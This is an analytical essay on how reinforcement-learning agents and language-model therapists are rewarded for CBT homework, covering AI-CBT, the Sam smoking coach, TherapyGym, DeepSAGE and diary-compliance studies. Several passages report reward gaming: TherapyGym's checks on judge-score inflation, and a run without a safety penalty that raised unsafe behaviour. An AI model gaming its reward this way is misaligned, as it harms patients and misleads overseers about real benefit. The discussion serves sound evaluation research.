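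Suppose the agent predicts a reward of 0.44 for a patient after a recorded message, 0.47 after a short call and 0.49 after a long one. After costs, these become 0.44, 0.45 and 0.43, so the agent chooses the short call even though it predicts that the long one would help her most. If the interference answers, which run from 0 to 10, were scaled evenly, each point was worth 0.05. A long call then had to lower interference by 1.2 points more than a recorded message, or bring an equivalent gain in steps, before the agent would choose it. Gajane and colleagues warn that a cost term could, in the extreme case, completely determine the agent's decisions.

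Skill practice was part of the agent's state, the information it used to choose actions, but not part of its reward. Patients rated how well they had accomplished that day's practice from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), a question that mixes completion with practice quality. A week of 2s could lead the agent to predict little benefit from a recorded message and choose a call instead. High ratings did not directly increase the agent's reward, so it had no incentive to coax them out of patients, which is one argument for keeping practice in the state.

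The step count is closer to a homework reward than the protocol's wording suggests, because walking was an assigned exercise. But it covers only that exercise. Twenty minutes of relaxation add no steps, and a patient who has learned pacing may stop a walk early to avoid a flare-up. Over ten weeks, rewarding the *change* in steps can also lower the reward for a patient who is doing very well. If she starts at 4,000 steps a day and exactly meets eight goals in a row, each 10 per cent higher than the last, she reaches almost 8,600. If she then stays at that level, the step part of her reward is lower than it was while her daily count was rising.

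### The trial's results

Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, tested AI-CBT on 278 veterans with chronic back pain. The veterans' average age was 64, and almost nine in ten were men. The researchers assigned 1.4 times as many patients to AI-CBT as to the comparison group, to give the agent more people to learn from. Comparison patients could have a standard course of ten 45-minute phone sessions with a therapist. The trial was designed to test whether AI-CBT was noninferior, meaning not worse than the standard course by more than a set margin.

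The main outcome was the score on the Roland-Morris Disability Questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning greater disability. According to the trial's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, the AI-CBT group scored 0.72 points lower than the comparison group at three months (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) and 1.24 points lower at six months (from 2.48 lower to no difference). Both results met the criterion for noninferiority. At six months, 37 per cent of AI-CBT patients had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19 per cent of the comparison group.

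The average difference between the groups was about one point out of 24 and may be zero, although the last pair of figures makes AI-CBT look clearly better. The secondary outcomes did not differ significantly. It is safer to conclude that AI-CBT patients did about as well with much less therapist time. According to the abstract, AI-CBT used less than half the therapist time of standard CBT. Healio quotes the paper as giving a figure of 30 per cent of the time that weekly 45-minute sessions would require. Simulations before the trial had predicted 93 per cent of the usual gain in physical activity with 44 per cent of the therapist time.

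In the AI-CBT group, 82 per cent of patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57 per cent of the comparison group. The figures aren't quite comparable, because a completed week of AI-CBT could consist of a recorded message, while patients in the comparison group had to be free for 45 minutes.

### Why the trial doesn't isolate the reward

AI-CBT differed from the standard course in at least four ways. Patients reported every day, many sessions were shorter, some sessions needed no live therapist, and an agent chose among the options. Any of these could explain the result. To find out what the reward contributed, researchers would need another group with the same calls and the same three options, but a different way of choosing among them. The choice could be made at random, by a fixed schedule that steps everyone down to recorded messages, or by an agent trained on skill practice.

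There is some reason to think the recorded messages produced much of the benefit. *Cooperative pain education and self-management (COPES)*, the protocol for another trial with veterans, combined daily automated calls with weekly recorded feedback for every patient in one arm, and compared this with in-person CBT. MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain* reports on a larger trial, with 764 patients. Those who did CBT on their own, with weekly personalised recorded feedback from a coach, had modestly better results for pain interference than those who saw a clinician. If recorded feedback works that well without a learning agent, an agent that often picks it could score well under almost any reward that penalises therapist time.

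Evidence of learning would be more specific to the agent. Gajane and colleagues cite a companion paper which found that patients' outcomes improved on average as the programme gained experience. A useful reward should produce this improvement, but the therapists' own growing experience could too. The protocol's plan to compare early and late patients in both groups was a good way to separate these explanations. If the gap between AI-CBT and standard CBT widened over the trial, the therapists' experience could not easily explain it, since the same therapists treated both groups.

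Even if the trial had shown conclusively that AI-CBT's agent learned, it would provide little evidence about whether practice is a good proxy for recovery. Half of the agent's reward was the patient's own rating of how much pain interfered with life, which is close to the disability that the trial measured at the end, so the agent was partly optimizing for the outcome itself. An agent trained on practice ratings alone could have chosen different sessions and done better or worse. Healio quotes the trial's researchers as saying that they made some design decisions with incomplete information and that other features might have led to other results.

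Outside researchers can explore part of this question because Piette (2022) published the patients' reports, the reward scores and the agent's choices in *Dataset #2 for Piette et al, Data in Brief*. Gajane and colleagues used data of this kind from 168 patients to simulate 50,000 interactions and vary the information in the agent's state. When they removed both interference questions from the state, the average reward fell from 0.446 to 0.434 for men and from 0.457 to 0.416 for women. All six reported versions of the state include skill practice, so the published comparison doesn't show how much the practice rating helped the agent. Rerunning the simulation with practice as the reward would show whether the agent's choices change, but not whether the new choices would help patients recover faster.

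The agent also depends on people answering the phone. In the trial it had the data it needed for 94 per cent of its decisions. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* describes a later system, PowerED, which chose between brief automated calls, longer automated calls and live counselling. Participants answered only 51 per cent of its daily calls, and the share who answered at least once in a week fell from 89.5 per cent in week 1 to 65.9 per cent in week 12. PowerED's agent could use that week's answers for its decision in 73 per cent of patient-weeks. Such an agent learns mostly from people who keep answering, who may not be those who most need a different kind of session.

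### Sam, a coach that tried to increase effort

Sam's reward was more like a reward for homework. In *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023) had daily smokers chat with Sam by text in up to five sessions. The study was not CBT, but it followed the same cycle of assignment, practice and review. Sam assigned small preparatory activities, such as tracking when they smoked or picturing the person they wanted to become. Half of the activities were about exercise, which may make quitting easier. At the next session, Sam asked how the activity had gone and how much effort the person had put into it, from 0 to 10.

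Sam picked the activity at random. What the agent learned to choose was the persuasion that went with it, and it had five actions:

- citing experts who recommend the activity (authority)
- appealing to the person's own decision to change (commitment)
- pointing to what other people think or do (consensus)
- asking for a plan of the form "if this situation arises, then I will do the activity"
- no persuasion at all

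The state came from people's answers to questions that Sam asked just before trying to persuade them. The researchers started with eight questions about capability, opportunity and motivation, and kept the three that made the most difference to the agent's estimates: whether people wanted to do the activity, whether they had something to remind them of it, and whether they felt they needed to do it. They scored each answer as 1 if it was at or above average and 0 if it was below, which gives 2³ = 8 possible states. A person in state 111 is at or above average on all three questions, and a person in state 000 is below average on all three.

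The reward converts the effort rating e to a scale from −1 to 1, with the average effort ē in the middle:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 + \dfrac{e}{\bar{e}} & \text{if } e < \bar{e} \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{10 - e}{10 - \bar{e}} & \text{if } e > \bar{e} \end{cases}$$

Average effort earns 0. If the average were 6, an effort of 3 would earn −0.5 and an effort of 8 would earn 0.5.

LinUCB scores each choice by the reward that follows it, whereas Sam's algorithm also counted effort in later sessions. Effort one session later counted at 85 per cent of its value, effort two sessions later at 85 per cent of that, and so on. This matters for homework because a message can affect how a person feels about the next exercise as well as this one. A nagging message that gets the activity done on Tuesday but leaves the person less willing on Friday scores worse under this rule than under one that counts only Tuesday's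 effort. If a long call in AI-CBT taught a skill that helped the patient three weeks later, the agent would have given the call no direct credit for that benefit.

Of 760 people who started the first session in the early summer of 2021, 518 completed the fifth. The researchers obtained 2,366 samples from 671 of the 760, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Sam chose its persuasion strategies at random in the first two sessions, then followed a different policy for each of four groups.

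A person's state helped predict effort, most clearly at the extremes. The average reward was −0.52 in state 000 and 0.25 in state 111. Predictions that used the state were off by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.45 for predictions from fixed traits such as conscientiousness and smoking status. The advantage is small, and an error of 0.41 is large on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers then simulated Sam always using the best policy it could learn from these data. After 20 rounds, 63 per cent of the simulated people were in state 111, but 7 per cent were in state 000, where people tend to make the least effort. After 100 rounds, the average reward was 0.17 under the best policy, 0.02 if Sam used all five actions equally and −0.13 under the worst policy. With an average effort of 6, a reward of 0.17 corresponds to an effort rating of about 6.7, so the best policy raises the rating by well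 under one point out of ten compared with using all five actions equally.

Even that may be optimistic, because Albers and colleagues computed the best policy from all of the samples and then tested it on simulated people from the same study, which favors a policy that happens to fit that study's quirks. They also assumed that a message works as well the twentieth time as the first. They say they did not assess how their approaches would affect real people's behavior, and they suggest testing the best ones in practice next.

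Effort also doesn't clearly match any of the four things a homework reward could count. Someone who found an activity easy could complete it well and report a 3, while someone who struggled for an hour and gave up could honestly report an 8. An exercise should take less effort as people get better at it, so an agent rewarded for effort could lose reward when practice works. None of the study's research questions was about whether anyone quit smoking.

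### From effort to competence

In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) reused four datasets, including the samples from Sam, to test language models as a source of training data. The other three datasets come from separate studies of behavior change, in which the agent's choices were closer to a therapist's decisions.

In one of them, the agent chose the activity itself from a set of 53 for quitting smoking, and the reward was the increase in six competencies, such as practical skills and a clear picture of one's future identity. No one tested the users' skills. The increase depended on how much effort users spent and how much each activity was supposed to contribute to each competency, so the reward was still effort, weighted by the activity's assumed benefits. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from treating all homework as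 equal, but it is only as good as the weights. If a user put real effort into an activity and learned nothing, the system would still record a gain in competence.

Another study based the agent's reward on effort itself and gave the agent a single decision, whether a person should receive feedback from a human. This decision resembles AI-CBT's weekly choice, but the state described the smoker's outlook: how important preparing to quit seemed, how confident the person felt, and how welcome human feedback would be. In the last of the four studies, which was about mental well-being, the agent set challenges based on four coping strategies. The researchers modelled whether users completed the challenges, taking into account how tired they were and whether they had completed one the day before. They also kept a count for each strategy and included a penalty related to diversity, presumably to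 stop the agent from repeatedly setting the kind of challenge people tended to complete.

Learning this way takes a lot of data. Each of the three smoking studies yielded about 1,700 to 2,400 samples, and an agent that learns from scratch makes poor choices for its first users. Albers, de Groot and colleagues asked whether a language model could supply the samples instead. They had the model imagine a user in a given state receiving a given action, such as human feedback for someone who thinks quitting is unimportant but feels confident, and predict the effort she would report and her next state. They then trained an agent on thousands of these predictions and tested it in a simulation built from the real data.

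The study tested five open-weight models, ten wordings of each prompt, and several prompting methods. Agents trained on the generated samples did better than simple baselines, so such samples can be useful when there are no real ones. The models also predicted about as well as human raters who had the same information. But both fell short of real behavioral data, and rewording a prompt could make a fairly large difference. Newer models may narrow the gap. Starting with a policy trained this way could spare the first users some bad choices, provided that the agent then keeps learning from real people. For homework, the method is also limited because the model predicts what people would *say* about their effort, so even a perfect prediction would include whatever they overstate. Training a language-model therapist on simulated patients relies even more on simulation, since those patients have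 no week between sessions.

### What each system could check

| | AI-CBT | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | change in steps and pain interference, minus the cost of therapist time | effort on the last assigned activity |
| Role of practice | in the state, as a daily rating from 0 to 10 | in the reward, as an effort rating |
| Who reported | the patient, by phone keypad each day | the user, in the next session |
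| Possible check on the report | the pedometer, for steps only | none for effort |
| Test of the learned policy | randomised trial with disability as the outcome | simulation of future effort |

Sam's reward was closer to homework than AI-CBT's but harder to verify. The pedometer is less of a safeguard than the word "objective" in the protocol implies, because the agent received the number the patient entered, not a reading from the device. Still, the pedometer could show that a patient who entered 6,000 steps had walked only 3,000, while no comparable record could show that a smoker had overrated her effort on an activity. Sam also complimented people who reported a lot of effort, which could encourage higher ratings at the next session even if their effort had not changed.

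AI-CBT's second safeguard was the disability questionnaire at three and six months. This was also self-reported, but research staff collected it by phone and the score didn't count toward the agent's reward. If the agent had raised its reward without helping anyone, the two groups' disability scores could have shown that. Sam's study measured a policy's simulated success with the same effort ratings the policy was built to increase, so a policy that made people report more effort without making more would have looked as successful as one that increased their actual effort.

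## Language-model therapists rewarded for setting homework

AI-CBT and Sam could learn only after a real person reported back. Developers of language-model therapists usually avoid that wait by training the therapist on conversations with a *simulated patient*, played by a second language model. A third model, the judge, scores the therapist on each finished conversation, and that score becomes the reward. The score can include credit for assigning an exercise, but not for the patient completing it.

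### How TherapyGym trains a therapist

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) made homework an explicit part of such a reward. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-instruct, a small open-weight model, and prompted it only to act as a professional online CBT therapist and be "colloquial and concise". Another small model, Gemma3-4B, played the patients, using profiles that each contained a history, core beliefs, a current situation and the thoughts it triggered. In one profile, a man loses confidence in a website he is building and takes every setback as a sign that he is worthless. The researchers took 106 profiles from an earlier project and generated more to bring the total to 13,093.

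Each conversation had ten turns, five for each side, which Huang and colleagues compare to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored the therapist from 0 to 6 on each item of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, including the homework item, which covers whether the therapist assigned CBT homework for the coming week. It also marked four kinds of unsafe behaviour: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious trouble with daily functioning.

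Human raters agreed too little on two of the scale's eleven items, so the team left those out of the reward. The other nine each count from 0 to 1:

$$R(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{\text{score}_i(d)}{6} \; - \; 0.1 \times \text{violations}(d)$$

Here d is the whole conversation, and violations(d) is the number of unsafe behaviours in it, from 0 to 4. Homework makes up one ninth of the skill part, so a therapist who never sets any can still earn most of the reward.

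The printed formula adds the nine skill scores, but elsewhere the paper describes the reward as a weighted average, and the difference matters for safety. In a sum, one extra point for homework adds 0.17 to the reward, more than a safety violation subtracts. In an average, it adds only 0.02, and one violation cancels more than five such points. The average seems more likely, because Huang and colleagues report that a penalty of 0.2 per violation often made the reward negative early in training. The untrained model averaged 0.16 on the nine skills and committed about 1.5 violations per conversation, so that penalty would have subtracted about 0.3, enough to make an average negative but not a sum of about 1.4.

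At each training step, the therapist model talks to 16 simulated patients, four times each, and the judge gives every conversation a single score. The training method, GRPO, compares the four conversations with the same patient, then adjusts the therapist's weights so that the wording of the better ones becomes more likely and the wording of the worse ones less likely. Because conversations are compared only with others involving the same patient, the therapist isn't penalized for being assigned a difficult patient.

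Every word the therapist produces in a conversation gets the same score. If the best of four conversations happens to end with a diary exercise, that training step reinforces the greeting as much as the exercise. Training can isolate the effect of homework only over many groups of conversations. The main run took 280 steps and 17,920 conversations, lasted under four and a half hours and cost about 700 dollars, most of it for the judge. A run that waited a real week for each patient's homework would take more than five years if the steps ran one after another.

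### Homework scores before and after training

Two CBT-trained clinicians, who both co-authored the paper, rated 20 conversations from the model before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. On the scale from 0 to 1, their average rating across the nine skills rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and their homework rating rose from 0.01 to 0.36. The judge model's homework score for the same conversations rose from 0.00 to 0.17. After training, both the clinicians and the judge scored homework lowest of the nine skills.

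| Scorer and patients | Homework before | Homework after |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians, 20 conversations per version | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Judge model, same conversations | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30 conversations per version | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini, same 30 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1, same 30 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Judge model, patients from the Consistent MI simulator | 0.00 | 0.075 |
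| Judge model, patients from the SimPatient simulator | 0.00 | 0.125 |

All the scorers agree that the trained model sets more homework, but they disagree widely about how well it does this. On the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory, the clinicians' score of 0.36 converts to about 2.2 and the judge's 0.17 to about 1. The gain shrinks when the patients come from a simulator the model did not train with.

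Larger models have also scored low. Huang and colleagues tested eight models as therapists, including GPT-5, and all struggled to set an agenda and assign homework. They suggest these procedural steps may need more explicit training than a general prompt provides. Five short replies also leave little room to understand a problem and then plan an exercise for it.

The therapist's prompt may be a larger part of the explanation, since it never mentions homework. In a separate comparison, the team tested GRPO against software that revised the prompt using the judge's scores as feedback and left the model's weights unchanged. Revising the prompt brought the homework score to 0.34, about twice GRPO's 0.17, although GRPO had the higher average over the nine skills (0.59 against 0.49).

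A third method, DPO, uses the same reward as GRPO but learns from pairs of conversations. For each patient, the team took the highest- and lowest-scoring of four conversations, provided their rewards differed enough, and trained the model to prefer the better one. The average over the nine skills rose from 0.23 to 0.34, while homework fell from 0.02 to zero. A model can therefore score considerably higher on this reward without setting any homework.

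### Checks against inflated scores

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to raise those scores without giving better therapy. Huang and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Two judges from other model families, which had no part in the training, also preferred the trained therapist overall. So did a clinician from outside the project, who rated ten conversations from each version without knowing which was which. The clinician's ratings averaged 0.69 for the trained version and 0.19 for the other. This check was small, with one clinician and 20 conversations, but it didn't depend on the training judge or the paper's co-authors.

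The team also tested whether the judge's scores could be artificially raised. In each of 320 sessions, they rewrote two or three of the therapist's replies to include CBT terms without improving the content. The average number of such terms rose from 1.9 to 6.4, but the overall score fell from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the replies longer didn't raise the score either. These results rule out the crudest kind of reward gaming, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that subtler kinds remain possible.

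The two skills left out of the reward are a better test, because training could not target them directly. One is guided discovery, in which the therapist's questions lead patients to their own conclusions. Its score rose from 0.09 to 0.71 with one unfamiliar patient simulator and from 0.04 to 0.73 with the other, so the model probably learned something general about conducting a CBT conversation. However, human raters had agreed least about this skill, so its scores are the hardest to trust.

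The judge's scores also tracked the quality of human therapists' sessions. Across 133 real counselling sessions that other researchers had labelled as high or low quality, the judge's scores averaged 0.41 for the high-quality sessions and 0.13 for the low-quality ones. For homework, the averages were only 0.14 and 0.05. The labels applied to whole sessions, so they provide little evidence about whether the judge can tell a good assignment from a poor one.

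The judge scored the average rate of violations at 0.43 after training without the safety penalty, compared with 0.13 with the penalty and 0.38 before any training. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the model gaming the skill scores. The homework score was almost the same with and without the penalty (0.17 and 0.18), so it did not reflect the higher rate of violations.

### Why the reward ends with the conversation

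These checks measure whether the therapist talks more like a good CBT therapist, not whether a patient would do the homework. In one of the paper's annotated conversations, a patient who is anxious about intimacy agrees to try small steps. The trained therapist replies with a "micro-trust experiment", which includes writing down one observation a day. The clinical notes beside the conversation describe this as a concrete and collaborative assignment. But it comes in the tenth and last turn, so the conversation ends before the simulated patient can say whether a daily note is possible or try writing one.

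Let w be the week after conversation d, and let C(w) be 1 if the patient completes the exercise and 0 if not. Two rewards for homework are then possible:

$$\text{reward for assignment} = f(d), \qquad \text{reward for completion} = \mathbb{E}[\,C(w) \mid d\,]$$

The second expression is the probability that the patient does the exercise after that conversation. Huang and colleagues' reward is of the first kind. The software computes it after the therapist's final turn, updates the weights and moves on to other patients. The training does not include w, so differences between weeks cannot change the reward.

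Suppose one version of the therapist asks Ruth to eat in the canteen on Thursday with the colleague she likes, and another asks her to eat there on Thursday and note what happens. The judge gives both assignments a 4. If 80 in 100 patients like Ruth would do the first and 30 in 100 the second, a reward for completion would be much higher on average for the first. The reward for assignment is the same for both, so GRPO won't reinforce one over the other unless their scores on some other skill differ.

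The judge could use more of what the conversation contains. For their analysis of sample conversations, Huang and colleagues worked with a CBT specialist to list signs of good homework. A good assignment is concrete and measurable, has clear steps, fits the theme of the session, and comes with a question about how likely the patient is to follow through. These signs overlap with Beck's advice to therapists. If they make completion more likely, scoring each of them would bring f(d) closer to the probability of completion, but only evidence from patients can confirm that they do. A judge that scores signs of follow-through could also favour trivial assignments.

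Rewarding assignment still has some value for a model that rarely sets homework at first, because patients can't complete homework that nobody sets. The trials of therapy with and without homework also support having the model assign some. Once the model does so reliably, though, a higher assignment score is weak evidence that patients are practicing more.

### A reward for self-disclosure

*DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) includes homework in the therapy session, but almost nothing in its reward concerns homework. The system conducts a first CBT session in eleven stages, from the greeting to the client's feedback. Stage ten is "review homework", which in a first session presumably means going over the newly assigned exercise. A controller moves to the next stage when the client's latest reply is close enough to a written description of the current stage's goal, or after three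 turns regardless. The session can therefore pass through stage ten without the client agreeing to anything.

Reinforcement learning controls a smaller decision, the intention behind the counsellor's next reply. The seven options include offering support, clarifying and identifying feelings, but not planning an exercise. A language model then writes a reply that fits the chosen intention. With the weights that Zhang and colleagues chose, the reward for each turn is:

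$$R_t = 0.5 \times \text{relevance} + 0.5 \times \text{self-disclosure} - 0.001 \times \text{turns in this stage}$$

The relevance score estimates how well the counsellor's reply follows from the client's words and serves the stage's goal. The self-disclosure score counts the client's first-person pronouns and mentions of personal matters such as family or work. Homework can affect the reward only through the relevance score, and mainly in stage ten.

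The self-disclosure half of the reward can even favour a refusal. If Ruth answers "Yes, Thursday works", she uses no first-person pronoun and mentions nothing personal. She would score higher with "I can't, my family already thinks I make too much of this", which uses first-person pronouns and mentions her family. The refusal may be valuable in therapy because it reveals an obstacle, but this reward does not train the system to help her overcome it.

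Zhang and colleagues compared the system with six alternatives over 100 simulated sessions, with GPT-4o mini playing both counsellor and client. For clients with anxiety, the system scored 0.65 for self-disclosure. A version that chose among the seven intentions at random scored 0.61, and the best system without such intentions scored 0.49. Most of the gain therefore came from having the list of intentions, and learning which to choose added little. Learning helped more with finishing the session. The score for meeting the stage goals was 0.85, against 0.77 for random choice, and the counsellor needed 46 replies instead of 51.

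The paper presents these as differences in measures scored by a model, not as evidence that the system helps people. It also says the system isn't ready for use, because none of the seven intentions is to refer a client in crisis to help.

### What simulating the week would require

To reward homework completion in simulation, designers would have to model the days between the simulated Ruth's sessions. One way is to run several sessions with the same patient and keep a record between them. After Monday's conversation, a program could draw events from a list, such as a curt remark from Martin or a payroll deadline, each with a severity and a duration. It would update scores for her motivation, confidence and fear, decide whether she does the exercise, and pass a summary to both models at the start of the next session.

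The hard part of building the simulator is the rule that decides whether a simulated patient does the exercise. If the designers write the rule themselves, the agent will learn their assumptions. Suppose half of patients do an exercise if the therapist simply assigns it. In the simulator, making a plan such as "if it is noon, then I will walk to the canteen" raises this to 80 per cent, while discussing obstacles raises it to 60. Among real patients, making a plan raises it to 55 per cent and discussing obstacles to 70. The agent will learn to ask for plans, and 55 per cent of its real patients will do the exercise, 15 points fewer than if it had discussed obstacles.

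The designers could instead let the patient model decide whether the homework was done. If asked on Monday whether Ruth ate in the canteen, the model will give a plausible answer, but the answer won't be based on anything that happened. It may depend on how warm the last session was or on a line in the model's instructions. Huang and colleagues told their patient model to be hesitant and unwilling to change immediately, and a different adjective in that instruction could alter the completion rate of every simulated patient. Albers, de Groot and colleagues' work on smokers is another reason for caution, since the models they asked to predict people's effort fell short of real behavioural data.

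It would be safer to determine what the patient did before generating her account of it. A separate program would record that Ruth reached the canteen door and turned back, and the patient model would then generate what she tells the therapist. The reward would depend on the record, not on her account. Unlike the designers of a real app, the simulator's designers would know what she did, so they could check whether the agent gets patients to do more exercises or only to report more.

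The exercise also has to change the simulated patient, and doing it well has to change her more than doing it half-heartedly. Otherwise every completed exercise would have the same effect, and the simulator couldn't show when practice stops being a good proxy for recovery. The learning rule that Berwian and colleagues apply to patients could model this change, but someone would have to estimate its learning rate from real people, and the rate probably varies a great deal between them.

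The reward would also arrive later. Monday's assignment could be scored only at the next session, so each training example would need at least two conversations. If the software gave a single score to a course of six sessions, that score would cover thirty therapist replies instead of the five in one session, and training would need many more examples to identify which reply got Ruth to go into the canteen. Scoring each week separately would make this easier, but it could favour messages that work once and wear out the patient.

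### Testing a simulated week against real ones

Existing checks of simulated patients mostly test how they talk. In Huang and colleagues' study, a person correctly matched all 40 simulated conversations to ten patient profiles. Six mental-health professionals reviewed 18 of Zhang and colleagues' conversations and found that two thirds resembled real counselling. These results suggest that the patients stay in character and sound fairly natural. But a model could play Ruth convincingly for ten turns and still wrongly predict whether she would enter the canteen.

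A first test would use real records of assignments and what patients did with them. The simulator would receive the patient's history and the assignment, but not the outcome, and estimate the probability p that the patient completed it. The error is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a completed exercise and 0 for a skipped one. If patients completed 60 per cent of the exercises, always predicting 0.6 gives an error of 0.24. A simulator that can't get below this figure predicts individual patients' behaviour no better than the average completion rate does, even if its simulated patients sound lifelike.

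The simulator should also reproduce the differences between treatments. Haller and Watzke's patients, who were treated by telephone, did nearly all of their tasks, while little more than half of the panic app's users did the minimum number of exposures. A simulator in which patients nearly always do their homework might match the telephone result but would greatly overestimate how many app users did the minimum.

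The agent will choose what to say, so the simulator must correctly predict how changing the therapist's approach would affect the patient, as well as forecast accurately. Ordinary records can't show those effects reliably. Therapists may discuss obstacles mostly with patients who are already struggling, for example, which would make the discussion look harmful. Data from randomised choices are better. Sam chose its persuasion strategies at random in the first two sessions, so a simulator of those smokers could be tested on whether it ranks the strategies in the same order as the real effort ratings. A simulator for CBT would need similar data on homework, with the therapist's approach assigned at random and some evidence of completion beyond the patient's word.

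With data of that kind, designers might not need to simulate the week. They could train a model to predict from a session's transcript whether the patient will do the exercise, and use its prediction in place of the judge's homework score. The reward would still arrive at the end of the conversation, but it would be based on what real people did after similar conversations. The predictions would become unreliable as the therapist learned to say things that no therapist in the records had said, so the designers would have to keep collecting new sessions and retraining the predictor.

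The final test of the training would be a trial with patients. Such trials are possible, as Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Therabot, another language-model therapist, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety improved significantly. Clinicians would need to supervise Huang and colleagues' own therapist closely, because clinicians judged that even after training it failed to address a crisis in 20 per cent of conversations and serious trouble with daily functioning in 40 per cent. Comparing it with the untrained model would mostly show the effect of setting any homework, since the untrained model sets almost none. Comparing it with the version that had only a better prompt would be more informative, because both set homework and researchers could count how much of it patients did.

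## When users report exercises they did not do

Researchers and apps usually measure homework by asking patients how much they did. Ruth's app bases its reward on her answer, so it receives a reward of 1 whether she ate in the canteen or only said she did. Over-reporting, where a user reports more practice than they did, raises the reward without helping the user. Users who over-report aren't always lying, and the remedy depends on the cause.

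### How a false "done" gets into the record

Suppose the app shows that Ruth completed a canteen lunch on Thursday, but she never ate there. She may have tapped "done" knowing it was untrue. She may have ignored the app all week, then ticked every box on Sunday night and guessed at what she had done. She could also have misremembered a lunch from the week before as this week's. Or she may have counted an attempt as a completed lunch, because walking as far as the canteen door had taken all her courage.

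Late entries can be accurate. If Ruth ate in the canteen but logged it three days later, the count of completed exercises is still right, although she rated her fear from memory.

Clinicians also count homework generously. *Homework adherence in mindfulness-based cognitive interventions for female sexual dysfunction* (Bonato, Cardoso and Brotto, 2024) reviewed 30 studies and found that only nine explained how they had measured homework. Several of the nine used a scale from 0 to 2 on which "notable efforts" received the top score, so Ruth's walk to the door might have scored a 2. On the stricter *Homework Compliance Form*, clinicians record what share of the week's homework the patient completed, so someone who listened to only 15 minutes of a 60-minute tape each day scores no higher than 25 per cent.

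The app's estimate rises by the same amount in all four cases. Asking on Thursday afternoon would help with late entry and faulty memory, and letting users report partial attempts would help with generous counting. Neither change would stop a user from deliberately reporting an exercise she did not do.

### Diaries with a hidden clock

To measure over-reporting, researchers need a second record that doesn't depend on what people say. *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* (Stone, Shiffman and colleagues, 2002) used diary binders fitted with electronics that recorded each opening. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) gave a fuller account. People with chronic pain were asked to rate their pain at three set times a day for 21 days. Going by the times they wrote on the cards, they made 90 per cent of the entries within 15 minutes of the set time, but the binder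 records showed that the true figure was 11 per cent. Widening the window to 90 minutes raised it only to 20 per cent, according to the trade magazine PharmaVoice.

Patients did not open the diary binder on 32 per cent of days, yet more than 90 per cent of the entries for those days were filled in with suitable times. The patients must have written them on other days. *Factors That Influence the Use of Electronic Diaries in Health Care* mentions patients who complete paper diaries in the parking lot before seeing the clinician.

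A second group used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry, and they made 94 per cent of their entries on schedule. The device prevented backdating and had other features to encourage prompt answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the second group was more honest. Several of the researchers also had ties to a company that supplied electronic diaries, which is a reason to want replication, though those ties can't explain why a binder stayed closed.

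Some of the same researchers tested whether people had simply forgotten to make entries on time. They gave 27 adults with chronic pain a wristwatch that signalled when each entry was due. Over 24 days, participants reported making 85 per cent of entries within a 30-minute window and 91 per cent within a 90-minute one, but the binders' records confirmed only 29 and 39 per cent. The signal helped, since the confirmed figure was higher than in the earlier trial without one. However, that figure fell over the three weeks, and most of the gap between reported and confirmed entries remained. An app's reminders would probably reduce late entry but not prevent it entirely.

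Writing down a pain rating late is a milder fault than claiming an exercise that never happened. Childhood asthma diaries are a closer comparison, because the child must first blow into a meter that measures how fast the air comes out. In *Peak flow diaries in childhood asthma are unreliable* (2001), 40 children aged 5 to 16 were asked to do this twice a day for four weeks and write each reading in a diary. The children and their parents didn't know that a chip in the meter also stored the readings. According to the diaries, the children did 95.7 per cent of the measurements, but the chip recorded only 77.1 per cent. In the first week, 56 per cent of the diary entries were correct. By the last week fewer than half were, mainly because the children or their parents invented more readings.

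*Diary keeping in asthma* (1993), an earlier study of written and electronic records, is less critical of patients. Three quarters of them wrote down at least one reading that differed from the electronic one, but such entries made up only 15 per cent of those made on the right day. That looks more like many people being careless now and then than a few people making everything up. The study suggests that unreasonable expectations and incomplete instructions may lead to poor diaries.

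How well these results carry over to CBT depends on the exercise. For a thought record, the writing is the exercise, so the diary studies apply almost directly. If Ruth writes about Martin on Sunday instead of Wednesday, she still weighs the evidence, though from a less fresh memory. To report a canteen lunch she hadn't done, she would have to invent an event and not just a time. The lunch is also only once a week, whereas the pain patients had 63 entries to make in three weeks and many more chances to fall behind. For both reasons, a gap as large as 90 to 11 is unlikely in reports of exposure.

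### Relaxation tapes that kept count

For years patients practised relaxation with a cassette, and researchers used the tapes to monitor whether they did. Hotz reviews these experiments in *The Role of Self-Efficacy in Adherence to Relaxation Practice*. Martin, Collins and colleagues (1981) described the first method in *Assessing compliance to home relaxation*. They added a one-second tone to the recording and asked patients to note after each session whether they had heard it, so that the notes could be compared with the tape. Hotz points out that the patients knew someone was checking, and that listening for a tone is an odd task for someone trying to relax.

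Taylor, Agras and colleagues (1983), in *Adherence to instructions to practice relaxation exercises*, gave 23 people with high blood pressure a tape recorder with a hidden circuit that registered when the tape started and stopped. They asked the patients to practise relaxation at least five times a week for eight weeks and to keep a diary. Adherence was 71 per cent according to the diaries, but the hidden record showed that only 39 per cent of the patients had practised as often as asked. Average practice fell from 6.1 sessions in the first week to 2.5 in the last.

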